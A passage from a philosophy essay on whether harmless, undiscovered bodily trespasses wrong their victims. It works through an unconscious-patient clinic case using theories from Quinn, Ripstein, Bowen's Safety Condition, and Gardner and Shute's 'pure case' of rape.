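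On this account, a trespasser need not be at fault. Suppose the clinic shows the strangers a forged consent form, and they believe it. They are not to blame, but they still infringe the patient's claim.

### Having the say over one's body

In 1989 the American philosopher Warren Quinn defended the view that harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them. His argument starts from the idea that a person's body and mind are parts of that person, rather than from property. It is therefore fitting, he held, that the person should have the primary say over what others may do to them. Denying them that say would be a grave indignity, because it would fail to recognise them as an independent being with purposes of their own. Quinn also thought that something is really yours only if your say over it can hold against the greater needs of others.

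This last step matters most for aggregation. In the Audience case, a utilitarian clinic counts the patient's objection as an expected loss of 10,000*p*, and the staff go ahead if the crowd gains more. The objection has some influence on the decision, but it cannot settle the matter once the crowd is large enough. Quinn would conclude that, under such a rule, the patient's hands don't belong to the patient. But "primary" say, unlike Nozick's side constraint, need not be final, so someone who accepts Quinn's argument could still think that a stranger's life outweighs a touch.

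A utilitarian could accept that bodies do not morally belong to anybody, and say that society treats them as though they did because doing so makes people safer and happier. Quinn had already denied that a person's authority over their body depends on promoting welfare. His reason was that people are independent beings who deserve recognition as such, but utilitarians think they give everyone that recognition by counting each person's interests equally. So they disagree about what recognising someone requires. I think Quinn's view is more plausible, because a person has little independence if others may override their refusal whenever doing so would increase overall welfare. But this rests on a judgment about what independence is worth, and the argument does not compel people who don't share that judgment to accept it.

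### Ripstein's uninvited sleeper

The Canadian legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006) made a related argument about the law in *Beyond the Harm Principle*. Mill had proposed the harm principle, which holds that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. A few sentences later he wrote that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Ripstein argued that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously has to abandon the harm principle.

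In Ripstein's best-known case, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves. Nothing is damaged, and nobody ever finds out. Ripstein thought any liberal would want the law to forbid this, although it does not harm you on any plausible account of harm. He proposed replacing the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", under which the state may restrict people's conduct only to secure their independence from one another. The sleeper has used something of yours for a purpose you did not choose, and the strangers in the clinic do the same with the patient's hands and face.

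Bird (2007), in *Harm versus sovereignty*, defended the harm principle. Mill's principle limits society's reasons for interfering with people, so it can allow interference with a harmless act when this is necessary to prevent harm to others. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, applies this to the sleeper. If a country forbade only harmful trespass in homes, more people would enter houses they believed to be empty than if it forbade all trespass, and some would find the occupants at home. Other residents would spend money on locks or feel less at ease in their own beds. Forbidding harmless trespass therefore prevents harm, so the harm principle permits the ban.

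This seems to me a successful defence of the law, but a less good account of what the sleeper did to you. Ripstein had already complained that a principle of this sort explains neither how the sleeper wrongs you nor why the law should make it a crime. Your grievance is about your own bed, and the harm principle's defender responds with a fact about other people's locks. Edwards thinks the principle can survive this objection too, because someone can hold that the law should forbid only moral wrongs, and only when doing so prevents harm. The wrong done to you then falls under the first condition. But a defender who takes this position needs some other account of the wrong, and Edwards accepts from the start that the sleeper has wronged you.

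Ripstein (2007), in *Legal moralism and the harm principle*, answered Bird the same year. Legal moralism is the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral, and Bird's reading of Mill makes that view harder to rule out. In 1959 the English judge Patrick Devlin argued that a society may suppress private immorality because the society could fall apart without a shared morality. If the law may forbid harmless acts whenever a ban would prevent harm elsewhere, Devlin's argument fails only if he was wrong about the facts. Mill surely wanted firmer protection for harmless acts than that.

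According to Steven Wall's *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), defenders of the harm principle often rely on personal sovereignty themselves to settle how the principle applies, and their critics then ask why they still need to mention harm.

Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, concludes that lawmakers need both the harm principle and the idea of sovereignty. The harm principle does not easily account for people who want to sacrifice their own interests for others. Forcibly preventing such a sacrifice may leave the person better off, but sovereignty explains why the law may still forbid the interference. If sovereignty were the only basis for prohibition, however, the law could protect people from harm only where the harm interfered with their sovereignty. Tadros finds this unattractive, especially for people who cannot govern their own lives, such as infants.

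Ripstein believes that anyone who touches an unconscious person takes over that person's powers for their own purposes. Tadros calls this odd, because someone in a coma has no power to do anything. Ripstein could reply that patients keep their powers during an operation, as owners keep their house while they are on holiday. That reply is reasonable for an anaesthetised patient who will wake in an hour. It is much harder to defend for someone who will never wake, yet most people think that strangers must keep their hands off that person too.

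In a later book, *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein wrote of people's "authority", rather than sovereignty, over their bodies and property. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, Gardner asked what justifies this authority. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, authority is normally legitimate when it helps the people under it to act on reasons they already have, as a good doctor's orders do. Ripstein replied that authority over one's body is different, because there are no prior reasons for others to get right, and what you say settles what they may do.

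Gardner answered that this still leaves us needing a justification from somewhere else. He agreed that people can use their authority foolishly without losing it, as when someone in their early twenties gets a giant squid tattooed across their face. For property, he suggested that giving owners wide control may lead to less waste and cruelty overall than any alternative, rather as democracy may be the least bad way to limit misrule. He also thought it sometimes matters more that people act freely than that they act wisely. A defender of bodily rights could adapt the argument about property, but that argument would then rest on the system's results, much as Mill's did.

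### Integrity without autonomy

Doctors and judges often explain the need for consent by appealing to autonomy, the idea that people should make their own decisions. Herring and Wall (2017), in *The Nature and Significance of the Right to Bodily Integrity*, argue that this confuses bodily integrity with autonomy. Someone can interfere with a decision about your body without touching you, for instance by refusing you a drug you want, and can touch you while you are making no decision at all. They argue that the body is where a person's self and the rest of the objective world are integrated, so breaching its integrity differs significantly from thwarting a choice and needs more justification.

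The distinction fits both the clinic's unconscious patient and the law of battery, the wrong of touching someone unlawfully. Herring and Wall cite a remark in a 2008 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest British court, that victims of battery need not show that they suffered anything beyond the infringement itself. The account seems weakest when it moves from what the body is to what others may do to it. A utilitarian could agree that people are their bodies and still ask why it matters that someone touched a person who felt nothing and lost nothing.

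David Archard, a British philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with a smaller example. Suppose someone swabs the inside of your mouth without your consent and does you no harm. Archard denied that the swab by itself violates your autonomy, because autonomy deserves respect in the critical choices of people's lives, and whether to have a swab taken is not one of them. He considered whether the swab might be wrong because acts of that kind put people at risk or, as a class, threaten autonomy, but decided that it is wrong because it is a bodily trespass. If Archard is right, someone who condemns the clinic for overriding the patient's autonomy is making the wrong criticism, even if the patient is awake.

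### What counts as a trespass

If there is a right against bodily trespass, we should be able to say what infringes it. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, observes that philosophers have written much more about the source of the right than about its scope.

Douglas begins with a doctor who, with excellent motives, secretly injects you with a vaccine that works and has no side effects. He thinks the doctor still infringes your right, though perhaps with enough justification not to violate it. On this view, a trespass requires neither harm nor a bad motive. I suspect most of us would think the doctor ought to have asked first, and ought at least to tell you now, even if you would have agreed. Utilitarians will probably be tempted to say that the doctor did well and leave it there.

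The simplest account of trespass is that one person touches another who has neither waived nor forfeited the right. This covers assault and surgery without consent, but it leaves out other clear cases. If Cressida sucks most of the oxygen out of the room where her friend Dan is asleep, she damages his organs without touching him. Such an act can be a trespass even when it does no harm. Douglas changes the example so that Dan has too much oxygen in his blood and removing oxygen from the room heals him, yet Cressida still needs his consent.

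Douglas therefore adds that someone can trespass by altering another person's body. The alteration has to be significant, because waving your hand near someone's arm and making the hairs quiver alters their body but is not a trespass.

Even a significant change to someone's body is not always a trespass. In one example, Ingrid warns Jarvis that a lion is loose in the neighbourhood so that he will be ready to run, and his stress hormones surge. Douglas doubts that this is a trespass, although it would be if she had caused the same surge with radiation or a gas. The difference is that her warning works through Jarvis's mind. On Douglas's minimal account, a person trespasses on someone's body by touching it, or by significantly altering it through non-psychological processes, if the other person has not waived or forfeited the right.

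On this account, changes to the body count only if they are significant, but any touch counts, however light. This distinction is convenient for anyone who wants to condemn the clinic, where the strangers do little more than touch, but the account gives no reason to think that a brief touch matters more than a draught of air.

Douglas sees a different problem with the minimal account. Suppose Kira shines flashing lights at Lex's closed eyelids while he sleeps, causing a tiny seizure that makes his foot twitch for several minutes. Or suppose Mana plays the sound of frying onions to the sleeping Nola so that her mouth waters. These methods work partly through the mind, so on the minimal account neither is a trespass. But producing the same twitching or salivation with magnets would be a trespass, and it is hard to see why the difference in method should matter.

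He considers two ways to widen the account. The first counts a significant alteration as a trespass when it works through processes that do not respond to the person's reasons. Frying onions make Nola salivate whether or not she has any reason to, whereas Jarvis would probably have stayed calmer if he had known that Ingrid was a prankster. The second counts an alteration as a trespass when the person can hardly resist it. The difficult case is Octavia's. She wears a perfume on a date with Pim to make him feel attracted to her, and it works by raising his dopamine, although it does not make her smell any nicer or tell him anything about her.

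| Case | Minimal account | Trespass if the process ignores the person's reasons | Trespass if the person can hardly resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid's warning about the lion | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Kira's flashing lights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mana's frying sounds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Octavia's perfume | No | Yes | Probably |

Douglas leaves this dilemma unresolved. The minimal account excludes the lights and the onions for no good reason, but either wider account risks counting ordinary perfume or a truthful warning as a trespass. The choice matters in practice because supermarkets use bakery smells to make people hungry and game designers use random rewards to keep players' dopamine high. Lawmakers usually treat a trespass on the body as a strong reason for regulation and give less weight to other complaints about such methods.

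The dilemma also makes it somewhat harder to defend the idea that the right does not depend on suffering. If the clinic used flashing lights to make a patient's foot twitch for an audience, Ripstein could object that it was using the patient's body for its own ends. Octavia is also affecting Pim's body for her own ends. Many people would probably distinguish the two cases by how much each victim would mind, but a defender of a right that does not depend on suffering needs another way to distinguish them.

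### Acting wrongly and wronging someone

A utilitarian and a defender of bodily rights may agree that the clinic with 100 strangers acted wrongly and still disagree about whether it wronged the patient. In *What the Utilitarian Cannot Think* (2015), Mark Nelson argued that utilitarians cannot say that a victim was wronged. Considering a real and shocking case of mistreatment, he allowed that they can say that the act caused pain, that pain is bad, that the act was impermissible and even that the person who did it was vicious.

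With 100 strangers, the clinic's total was −60, and a utilitarian condemns the clinic because refusing would have had a better total. On this view, the staff had a duty to do the most good, but they did not owe it to the patient in particular. They therefore have no more reason to apologise to the patient than to the frightened people in the town.

Utilitarians can reply that each person's interests matter separately, an idea Chappell developed in *Value Receptacles* (2015) against the charge that utilitarians see people as mere containers for well-being. You have nothing to regret when you swap one banknote for another of the same value, but you do when you spare one person pain at another's expense, even if you chose rightly, because the second person mattered for their own sake and has gained nothing. A utilitarian can therefore say that the staff wrong a patient when they give that patient's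 interests less weight than those interests deserve. A clinic that never considered the patient's 100 units of expected suffering has plainly done this.

I think this answers Nelson's claim as he states it, since it gives the utilitarian a wrong with a particular victim. But it gives the patient only a limited complaint. If the staff take full account of the patient's suffering and then admit 500 strangers whose pleasure outweighs all the losses, they have given every interest its full weight and the patient has no complaint. A patient who cannot find out what happened has no complaint either, unless control over one's body is an interest in its own right. Thomson holds that a justified act can still leave something owed, as when the rescuers in her example break the box. On the utilitarian view, the staff would owe the patient an apology or compensation only if giving it would do some good.

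## Rights that exist to guard against the risk of suffering

Someone can believe both that the patient has a right against the strangers and that this right exists for the sake of the patient's well-being. Philosophers call this the interest theory of rights. On this view, the staff owe something to this patient in particular because the patient has the right. The theory's main difficulty is with cases where the patient never suffers.

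### Raz's definition

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the theory an influential form in *The Nature of Rights* (Raz, 1988). On his account, a person has a right if and only if they are the kind of being that can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being (an "interest") is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. Patients have an interest in not waking to learn that strangers have handled them. If that interest is weighty enough to give the staff a duty to keep strangers out, patients have a right to have strangers kept out.

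Unlike Mill, Raz held that the right-holder's own interest has to be part of the reason for the duty. Fear in the rest of the town may make the duty more important, but it cannot by itself give the patient a right. Raz also thought that duties have "pre-emptive" force, which means that they replace some of the other reasons in a decision instead of being weighed against them.

Even so, Raz argued that rights cannot automatically override other people's interests, since rights themselves rest on interests. He saw "nothing essentially non-aggregative about rights". An interest theorist can therefore agree that the patient has a right and still think that a large enough gain to others would justify infringing it.

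Raz also held that a right can go against its holder's interests overall, as when someone owns property that is more trouble than it is worth. In his theory, people have rights because of general characteristics, such as being the person to whom someone made a promise, and those rights serve the interests they have as people of that kind. This suggests that patients might have a right against strangers simply as patients, even when it does them no good. Harmless wrongs raise the question of whether his theory can support this conclusion.

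### Roulette and Plane Crash

Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, defends the interest theory but thinks it needs revising. He thinks it explains why someone who breaks a duty wrongs a particular person, because the duty existed on that person's account and the wrongdoer failed to respond to this. But the theory does not easily account for acts that seem to violate people's rights without leaving them worse off.

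In Bowen's case Roulette, Shooter enters the bedroom of her sleeping housemate, Target, and plays one round of Russian roulette with her. The gun does not fire, and Shooter never plays again. In Plane Crash, an airline attendant takes a dislike to Passenger and refuses to let her board. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. Target's life goes just as it would have without the game, and the attendant's refusal saves Passenger's life, so on the counterfactual account of harm, neither woman is harmed. Yet Bowen thinks each would feel wronged, rather than merely judge that someone had acted badly.

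These cases also make it hard to say how stringent the rights are. Many theorists hold that a right is more stringent the more harm its violation would do to the holder, other things being equal. By that measure Target's right has no stringency, although few rights seem more important than the right not to have someone fire a revolver at your head for fun.

The Audience case is like Roulette whenever the patient does not find out, because the strangers have imposed a risk of harm that does not come about.

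### Two repairs that fail

Passenger arguably did lose something, since she missed her flight and had to change her plans. On what Bowen calls the Pro Tanto Thesis, some aspect of a person's well-being is enough to ground a right, even if the person ends up better off overall. This works for Passenger but fails in another case, Hitmen. A second hitman secretly follows the first on every job, hoping to step in if the first fails. When the first hitman shoots a victim, the victim loses only what the second would have taken a moment later. But surely the victim still had a right not to be shot by the first hitman.

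Perhaps we should ask instead how people fare in normal circumstances. Planes normally land safely, so being refused a seat normally leaves a passenger worse off. Bowen calls this view the Normality Thesis, and Hitmen is a problem for it too, because the second hitman always follows the first. Someone might reply that this is not normal for hitmen in general, so Bowen supposes that assassination agencies start sending them out in pairs. His more realistic example is polluting factories, which tend to cluster where there is cheap land and a river to take their waste. If any one of them would do all the damage alone, then in normal circumstances its neighbours would have poisoned the river anyway.

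*Rights, Harming and Wronging* (Kurki 2018) restates the interest theory in a related way, using a test devised by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer. A person holds the right that corresponds to a duty only if breaking the duty would bring about something "typically detrimental" to them. Being handled by strangers while unconscious might well count as typically detrimental, but that depends on which cases we consider. Across all such cases, patients often find out and suffer. In expertly run secret clinics they typically don't, and it would be strange if patients lost their right because clinics had become good at keeping secrets.

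### The Safety Condition

Bowen's own repair compares what happened with what could easily have happened. Philosophers often describe such possibilities as "possible worlds", complete ways that things might have gone, and call a world close if little would have to be different for it to be actual. Bowen borrows an illustration from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a breath of wind would have knocked the second one down, so only the first is safe.

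According to Bowen's Safety Condition, you have a right that I not do something only if my doing it would leave you worse off than you would have been in at least one close world, and by enough to place me under a duty. To apply it, we compare close worlds in which I do the act, including the actual one, with close worlds in which I don't.

In Plane Crash, we compare the actual world, in which the attendant turns Passenger away, with a close world in which she boards and the plane lands. In Hitmen, we compare the actual shooting with a close world in which neither hitman fires. In Roulette, the actual world contains no harm, so we instead compare a close world in which Shooter pulls the trigger and the gun goes off with the world in which she never enters the room. The loss is large in each comparison, so each victim can have a right.

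Bowen presents the condition as necessary for a right, but not sufficient. He needs this qualification because most of us could easily be made worse off by other people's actions. In Plane Crash, there is a close world in which a kinder attendant lets Passenger board and she dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had a right to be refused a seat. Bowen replies that an attendant who let her board would not have caused her death, killed her, or intended to kill her.

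The condition may also give people too few rights. Suppose a hundred more hitmen are waiting in case the first one fails. A world in which none of them fires is a long way from the actual one, so the victim may have no right against the first. Bowen considers two replies. One is that this world is closer than it looks, because the hundred changes needed to reach it are so similar. The other is to accept the result. In his view, people have rights against acts that make a difference to them or could easily have done so, and perhaps someone who really is doomed has no right that others not add another cause of their death.

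Bowen argues that what could easily have happened matters because, if it didn't, Shooter would avoid violating Target's rights by luck. If other people's well-being is important enough to give us duties, he says, we should not only avoid harming them but also take care that we could not easily have harmed them.

### Why the risk is not itself a harm

Bowen builds safety into the theory of rights rather than into the definition of harm. It would be simpler to say that Shooter harms Target by putting her at risk, because the interest theory would then need no repair, and Bowen concedes that this would give the same verdicts. But he does not believe that risk is harmful in itself. He also rules out unwanted rights partly by considering what people intend, and whether they do harm or merely allow it. These things can affect whether you have a right against someone, but they should not affect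 whether that person has harmed you.

Bowen defends the first reason in a separate paper, *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022). Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and both are electrocuted. If the risks were harms, the first victim would have suffered more harm, but it seems obvious that they have suffered equally. Bowen sets the harm of electrocution at 100 units and counts each risk as a fraction of it, which gives totals of 150 and 125. One could say that the harm of the risk disappears when the electrocution happens, but then one has to explain why.

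In the clinic case, this means that the risk of harm is not itself a harm to a patient who never finds out, though the clinic can still have infringed the patient's right.

### Evidence and risk

Some philosophers instead hold an evidence-relative view of rights, where the rights you have against others depend on the evidence available to them. On this view, Target in Roulette had a right that Shooter not pull the trigger, because Shooter's evidence was that the gun might fire, even though the chamber was empty.

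Bowen objects that, on this view, my rights change whenever other people get new evidence, though it seems more natural to say that they have learned something about which rights I already had. The view also implies that I have no right against an act that will hurt me if the available evidence gives no sign of the harm. The Safety Condition depends on the facts, including what could easily have happened, so the two views can have different implications for the clinic. In the table, "right" under the Safety Condition assumes that the patient meets any other requirements for having a right.

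| Clinic | Evidence-relative view | Safety Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The staff know that a nurse may talk | Right | Right |
| The staff have conclusive evidence of secrecy, but a forgotten camera is filming | No right | Right |
| The staff expect the patient to remember, but the drug makes this impossible and no other trace remains | Right | No right |
| Discovery is impossible and the staff know it | No right | No right |

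In the second row, the Safety Condition seems to give the better answer, since the patient may be about to see the film. The third row is less clear. The staff showed contempt for the patient by going ahead even though they thought the patient would remember, but a defender of the Safety Condition can criticise their attitude without saying that they infringed a right.

Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, raises a difficulty about who the victim is. In one example, someone does something today that will endanger anyone in a certain building tomorrow at noon. All the evidence suggests that Hector will be there and Bertha will be across town, but Bertha turns up instead. Lewinsohn argues that the common law would treat Bertha, not Hector, as the person wronged, because what matters is who is in the danger zone, regardless of what anyone could have known about that person. He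 concludes that our practices of holding people to account explain whom we count as victims, and that neither interests nor rights do.

This is awkward for a view on which each person's rights depend on the evidence about that person. The Safety Condition does better with Bertha, whom the act could easily have hurt. But Hector could easily have been in the building too, so the condition may give him a right as well. In the clinic case, Hector's counterpart is a patient who cancels the operation that morning, so the strangers handle whoever takes the next slot instead. Few of us would say that the clinic had wronged the patient who cancelled.

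In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, David McCarthy (1997) defends a more direct solution, that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. One objection is that this right would forbid driving a car. McCarthy, following Thomson, answers that people may infringe a right when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder, which he measures as the expected harm. Ordinary driving therefore needs little justification, whereas exposing someone to high levels of radiation would normally need more justification than anyone could provide.

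McCarthy rejects the suggestion that only high risks infringe rights. In one example, Smith can save money by dumping a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river, which gives a million people a risk of 1 in a million each. If dumping it in the pond is wrong, dumping it in the river surely is too. That is hard to explain if the smaller risk infringes nobody's rights, because there would be no infringements to add up.

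For the clinic's patient, the burden is the same expected loss a utilitarian would count. But McCarthy thinks the gain probably has to be much greater than the burden, and perhaps that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. Under that last condition, no number of strangers gaining 1 unit each could justify the visit. He also holds that anyone about to infringe a right should normally ask first, unless asking would be too difficult. That exception doesn't apply to the clinic, which could have asked the patient before the anaesthetic.

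McCarthy argues that you can compensate someone for bearing a risk by guaranteeing to make good the harm if it happens and paying nothing if it doesn't. This guarantee has the same expected value as an immediate payment, and nobody has to work out the probability. McCarthy was mainly thinking of death and physical injury. If we extend his account to distress, a clinic that gave this guarantee would owe a great deal to a patient who found out and nothing to one who never did, even though it infringed a right in both cases.

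### When nobody could find out

The Safety Condition usually protects the patient well. A nurse could gossip, the anaesthetic could wear off early or a stranger could take photographs. If any of these things could easily have happened, there is a close world in which the patient is 10,000 units worse off. The condition compares well-being in that world without multiplying the loss by its probability, so it can support a right even when the chance of discovery is 1 in 20,000. An improbable event can be close, as when a lottery ticket is one digit away from winning.

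But suppose the drug prevents any memory, the building has no cameras and the strangers don't know whose hands they touched. The patient is no worse off in any close world, so the Safety Condition seems to give the patient no right against being touched. An interest theorist could reply that touching the patient risks bruising or infection. Real clinics do carry that risk, but it only gives the strangers a reason to be gentle and wear gloves, not to leave the patient alone.

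The idea of taking care causes a worse problem. Bowen says that someone who puts the ball at the bottom of the hole has taken more care than someone who balances it on the cone. By the same reasoning, a clinic that shreds its records, which makes distress less likely, has taken more care of its patient than one that leaves them lying about. Yet if the patient found out, the shredding would probably seem like part of the offence.

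Bowen is also unsure whether a risk counts once we know that it will not materialise. He says that he would pay little or nothing to avoid such a risk, which suggests that close worlds stop mattering once we know that they will not come about. If so, a clinic that knew its nurse would keep quiet would infringe no right, even though she could easily have talked.

None of this refutes the Safety Condition as an account of rights against harm, which is how Bowen presents it. He says that people who deny that all rights rest on well-being should still want harm to explain the rights in his cases. They could accept the condition for Roulette and add a separate right against trespass for the clinic. But an interest theorist who wants to condemn the sealed clinic has to find another interest to explain why it is wrong.

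### An interest in control

Raz thought that an autonomous life is part of a good life, so people have an interest in not having others run their lives. An interest theorist could say that control over one's own body is valuable in the same way, whether or not it prevents suffering. The strangers would then set back the patient's interests just by touching the patient without permission. On the counterfactual account, the trespass would be a harm after all, because the patient's life would have gone better without it.

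Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, considers this reply to Ripstein's case of the stranger who naps in your bed. He has some sympathy for it, especially in the case of sexual relationships, but doubts that our belief in harmless wrongs depends on finding a damaged interest in each case. He also warns against inventing interests to fit the verdict. Suppose Sally claims that someone singing a nursery rhyme wrongs a person on another continent, because that person has an interest in the singer's silence. Her claim explains nothing unless she shows how the singing makes that person's life go worse.

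Healey brings this objection against the philosopher David Owens, who holds that people have a "permissive interest", an interest in certain acts wronging them unless they consent. On Owens's view, this interest explains why the uninvited sleeper wrongs you. Healey replies that it merely restates what we wanted to explain. Owens also thinks that such interests ground wrongs only where a suitable social convention exists, so in a society without that convention, surgery without consent would wrong nobody, setting aside any harm it did.

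An interest in control is less empty than this, because people recognisably want control, though they may not want it for its own sake. Bowen distinguishes wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means when he argues that risk is not a harm. If you want snow only so that you can ski, and then never go skiing, the snow does you no good. He thinks that people likewise want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. To test this, he imagines someone who doesn't mind a harm, because she would receive full compensation for it, but still minds being at risk of it. He finds her attitude very odd.

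The same test gives a different result for the clinic. If patients were told before surgery that strangers would handle them, and that they would certainly remember nothing and feel no distress, many would understandably still refuse. Their objection does not seem to depend on a fear of suffering, which is some evidence that they value control over their bodies for its own sake. This evidence is not conclusive, because hedonists, who think that only experiences affect well-being, will say that people can care about things that make no difference to how well their lives go.

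Bowen does not want to ground rights against harm in autonomy. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek has argued that imposing a risk narrows someone's options, much as a hidden trap closes off a path even if nobody steps there. Bowen replies that Target is asleep, and it is hard to say which option she loses. This objection has less force in the clinic case. The patient had chosen an operation without an audience, so the staff interfered with that choice by having one, even though the patient never learned of it.

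Healey instead uses the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. You could reasonably reject a principle that lets strangers use your bed whenever they like, because of your interests in privacy and autonomy. You can therefore expect people to stay out, and a stranger who ignores this wrongs you even if the visit harms none of your interests. But a clinic could propose a narrower principle that permits only undetectable handling of patients. To reject it, patients would have to appeal either to the worry of living under it or to an interest in control, which again raises the question of whether control matters in itself.

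If the interest theorist accepts an interest in control, the theory is very close to a bodily autonomy view. On both views, the strangers wrong the patient in the sealed clinic by making a decision that belonged to the patient. The interest theorist says it belonged to the patient because having that authority makes a life go better, whereas Quinn and Ripstein say a person's authority does not depend on its being good for them. Interests can also be large or small, so the interest theorist has to ask how much control a brief touch on the hand takes away. A utilitarian can count the same loss in the total, as in Eyal's argument from Mill. Utilitarianism and the interest theory then differ only over whether the loss also gives the staff a duty to the patient.

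The difference between the theories matters most for people who cannot exercise control. Bowen objects to autonomy-based accounts of risk because they leave out babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and an interest in control seems to leave them out too. An interest in avoiding suffering can protect some of them, since a baby can feel pain and fear. But neither interest obviously applies to a patient who will never wake. Someone who thinks that strangers should leave that patient alone must either say that people have interests in what happens to them after they permanently lose consciousness or appeal to the integrity of the body, as Herring and Wall do.

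## Violations that the victim never discovers

The hardest case for anyone who objects to the clinic because of the suffering it causes is a patient who wakes, as most surgical patients do, recovers normally and never learns that strangers were there. If there is no chance of discovery and no fear spreads through the town, the expected total in the Audience case is *n*, one unit for each stranger. The objector must then show either that the visit is wrong for a reason other than suffering or that the patient loses something despite never finding out.

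### The pure case

Philosophers usually approach this problem through an example from Gardner and Shute's *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000). A man rapes an unconscious woman, who is not injured and never finds out. He tells nobody, and a bus kills him as he leaves, which would have happened even if he had not raped her. Nobody's life goes any differently because of what he did. Gardner and Shute called this the "pure case" and held that the man still seriously wronged her.

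They defined harm as a change for the worse in someone's prospects, which excludes passing pains such as those from a competent dentist's drilling. Their stipulations also rule out harm on the counterfactual account, at least if only experience counts toward well-being.

They accepted that such cases are rare but thought them central, because the wrong occurs without its usual effects. They compared the wrong to breach of contract, which usually costs the other party something and, even when it doesn't, may weaken people's confidence in agreements. But a breach is wrong because someone broke an obligation they had taken on.

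A rare case may not show what makes ordinary cases wrong. Freedman (2021), in *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape*, cites a parallel objection by Victor Tadros about domestic abuse. Tadros accepts that abuse might occasionally cause no psychological trauma, but denies that this is any reason to think trauma is not central to the wrong. An act can be wrong for several reasons, and the reason that still applies in an unusual case may be a minor one in ordinary cases.

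### From the distress to the wrong

Gardner and Shute's argument starts from victims who do find out.

1. Victims who learn of such an act are typically distressed, and their distress is a reasonable response to it.
2. Distress about an event is reasonable only if something about the event gives a reason for it.
3. The distress cannot be its own reason. If the act was bad only because the victim later reacted badly, the victim had nothing to react to.
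4. So something was already wrong with the act, and it is still there when no distress follows.

Suppose the clinic's patient opens an envelope a year later and finds a photograph of strangers handling the patient's face. If only suffering matters, nothing bad had happened to the patient until the envelope arrived. The patient's horror would then be a kind of mistake, and a friend could reasonably advise getting over it. Gardner and Shute thought that this treats victims as irrational, which insults them on top of the injury.

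The argument also bears on the question Landsburg raised on The Big Questions, where he could find no general principle that separates a victim's distress from the distress of a man who hates other people's pornography. On Gardner and Shute's view, the victim's distress matters as it does because it responds to a wrong done to the victim. This suggests how to separate the two cases, but Landsburg would still need to know which acts wrong people, and the man who hates pornography has his own view about that.

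A utilitarian can try to explain the distress differently, as a reaction that is useful to have even when nothing bad has happened, because people who feel horror at being handled in their sleep will avoid those who might do worse. Fear of snakes is useful in the same way, even though some snakes are harmless. But that fear should fade once someone learns that the snake in front of them is harmless. If the patient learns that the strangers wore gloves, took no other photographs and have all since died, some of the horror may go, but most people would expect much of it to stay. This suggests that the horror was not only about danger.

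Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show how serious the underlying wrong is. Gardner later addressed this in *Reasonable Reactions to the Wrongness of Rape*, using promises as an example. People rely on a promise because it binds the person who made it, so their reliance cannot be what makes it binding. Yet reliance is often the strongest reason to keep a promise, and breaking one that everybody has forgotten matters very little. Gardner accepted that, in the same way, the victim's trauma might be most of what makes a rape serious, although there has to be some other wrong for the trauma to be about.

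Gardner relied on readers' reactions to judge how serious the wrong in rape is apart from the suffering it causes. People feel outrage at the pure case, even though they know that the rape is imaginary and that nobody in the story suffers. They feel nothing similar about a promise that everyone has forgotten or a lie that nobody heard. He concluded that the underlying wrong in rape is grave.

The same four-step test gives a weaker result for the clinic, where it should find a real wrong but perhaps not a large one. The philosopher Daniel Statman imagined a medical student who creeps into an unconscious person's room and studies their facial structure to revise for an exam, which is close to the Audience case with a single visitor. Statman thought the student acts wrongly, but much less so than a rapist, and he complained that Gardner and Shute's account did not explain the difference. Gardner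 replied that it did, because sex has a social meaning as an ideal relation between two people, and rape turns that ideal against its victim, while the student's visit does not.

### Whether the emotion comes first

In *The Story of Rape*, Watt (2014) argued that people feel revulsion at rape before they judge it to be the misuse of a person, and that philosophers later find reasons to fit the revulsion. In support, he cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on two people with injuries to parts of the brain involved in emotion. Both could reason well and make elaborate plans, but they could not evaluate those plans or act on them.

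This evidence suggests that people need emotion to make decisions, but it does not follow that emotions have no reasons behind them. Gardner replied that Watt himself describes emotion as a way of evaluating what has happened, and an evaluation may or may not fit what happened. Someone who discovers there is nothing to fear usually stops being afraid, though not always at once. Gardner also pointed out that he and Shute had wanted their example to outrage readers, because the outrage was part of their evidence.

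Gardner seems right about the structure of emotions, but Watt's doubt is harder to dismiss if we take it as a doubt about whether outrage is evidence of a wrong. Outrage at an imaginary case might be a response to a wrong in that case, or it might be a habit people acquired from cases in which victims do suffer. Hare would expect well brought-up people to feel it either way. People can't tell which explanation is correct by reflecting on their own outrage, though psychologists have tried to find out by experiment.

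Watt also described a man who writes a detailed account of an assault that never happened and sets out to read it to the woman it describes, who would believe it. A bus kills him on the way. Watt thought the man's plan was as wrong as the pure case.

In a version for the clinic, someone forges a video of strangers handling a patient whom nobody touched. If the patient sees it, they lose 10,000 units, as they would from seeing a genuine video. If the forger destroys it first, they lose nothing. If only suffering matters, a destroyed forgery is therefore equivalent to a visit that nobody discovers, provided the risks were equal. But a patient who sees the forgery can later be relieved to learn that the handling never happened, which is not possible for a patient who sees a genuine video. Gardner and Shute need only this difference, and Watt's story does not remove it.

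### Trauma without memory

Freedman instead disputes the assumption that the woman in the pure case is unharmed. Gardner and Shute held that, apart from physical injury, the harm of rape comes from the victim's own evaluation of it, as with shame or loss of trust. They noted that psychiatric injury might be a borderline case but did not pursue the point. Freedman argues that this picture of trauma is outdated.

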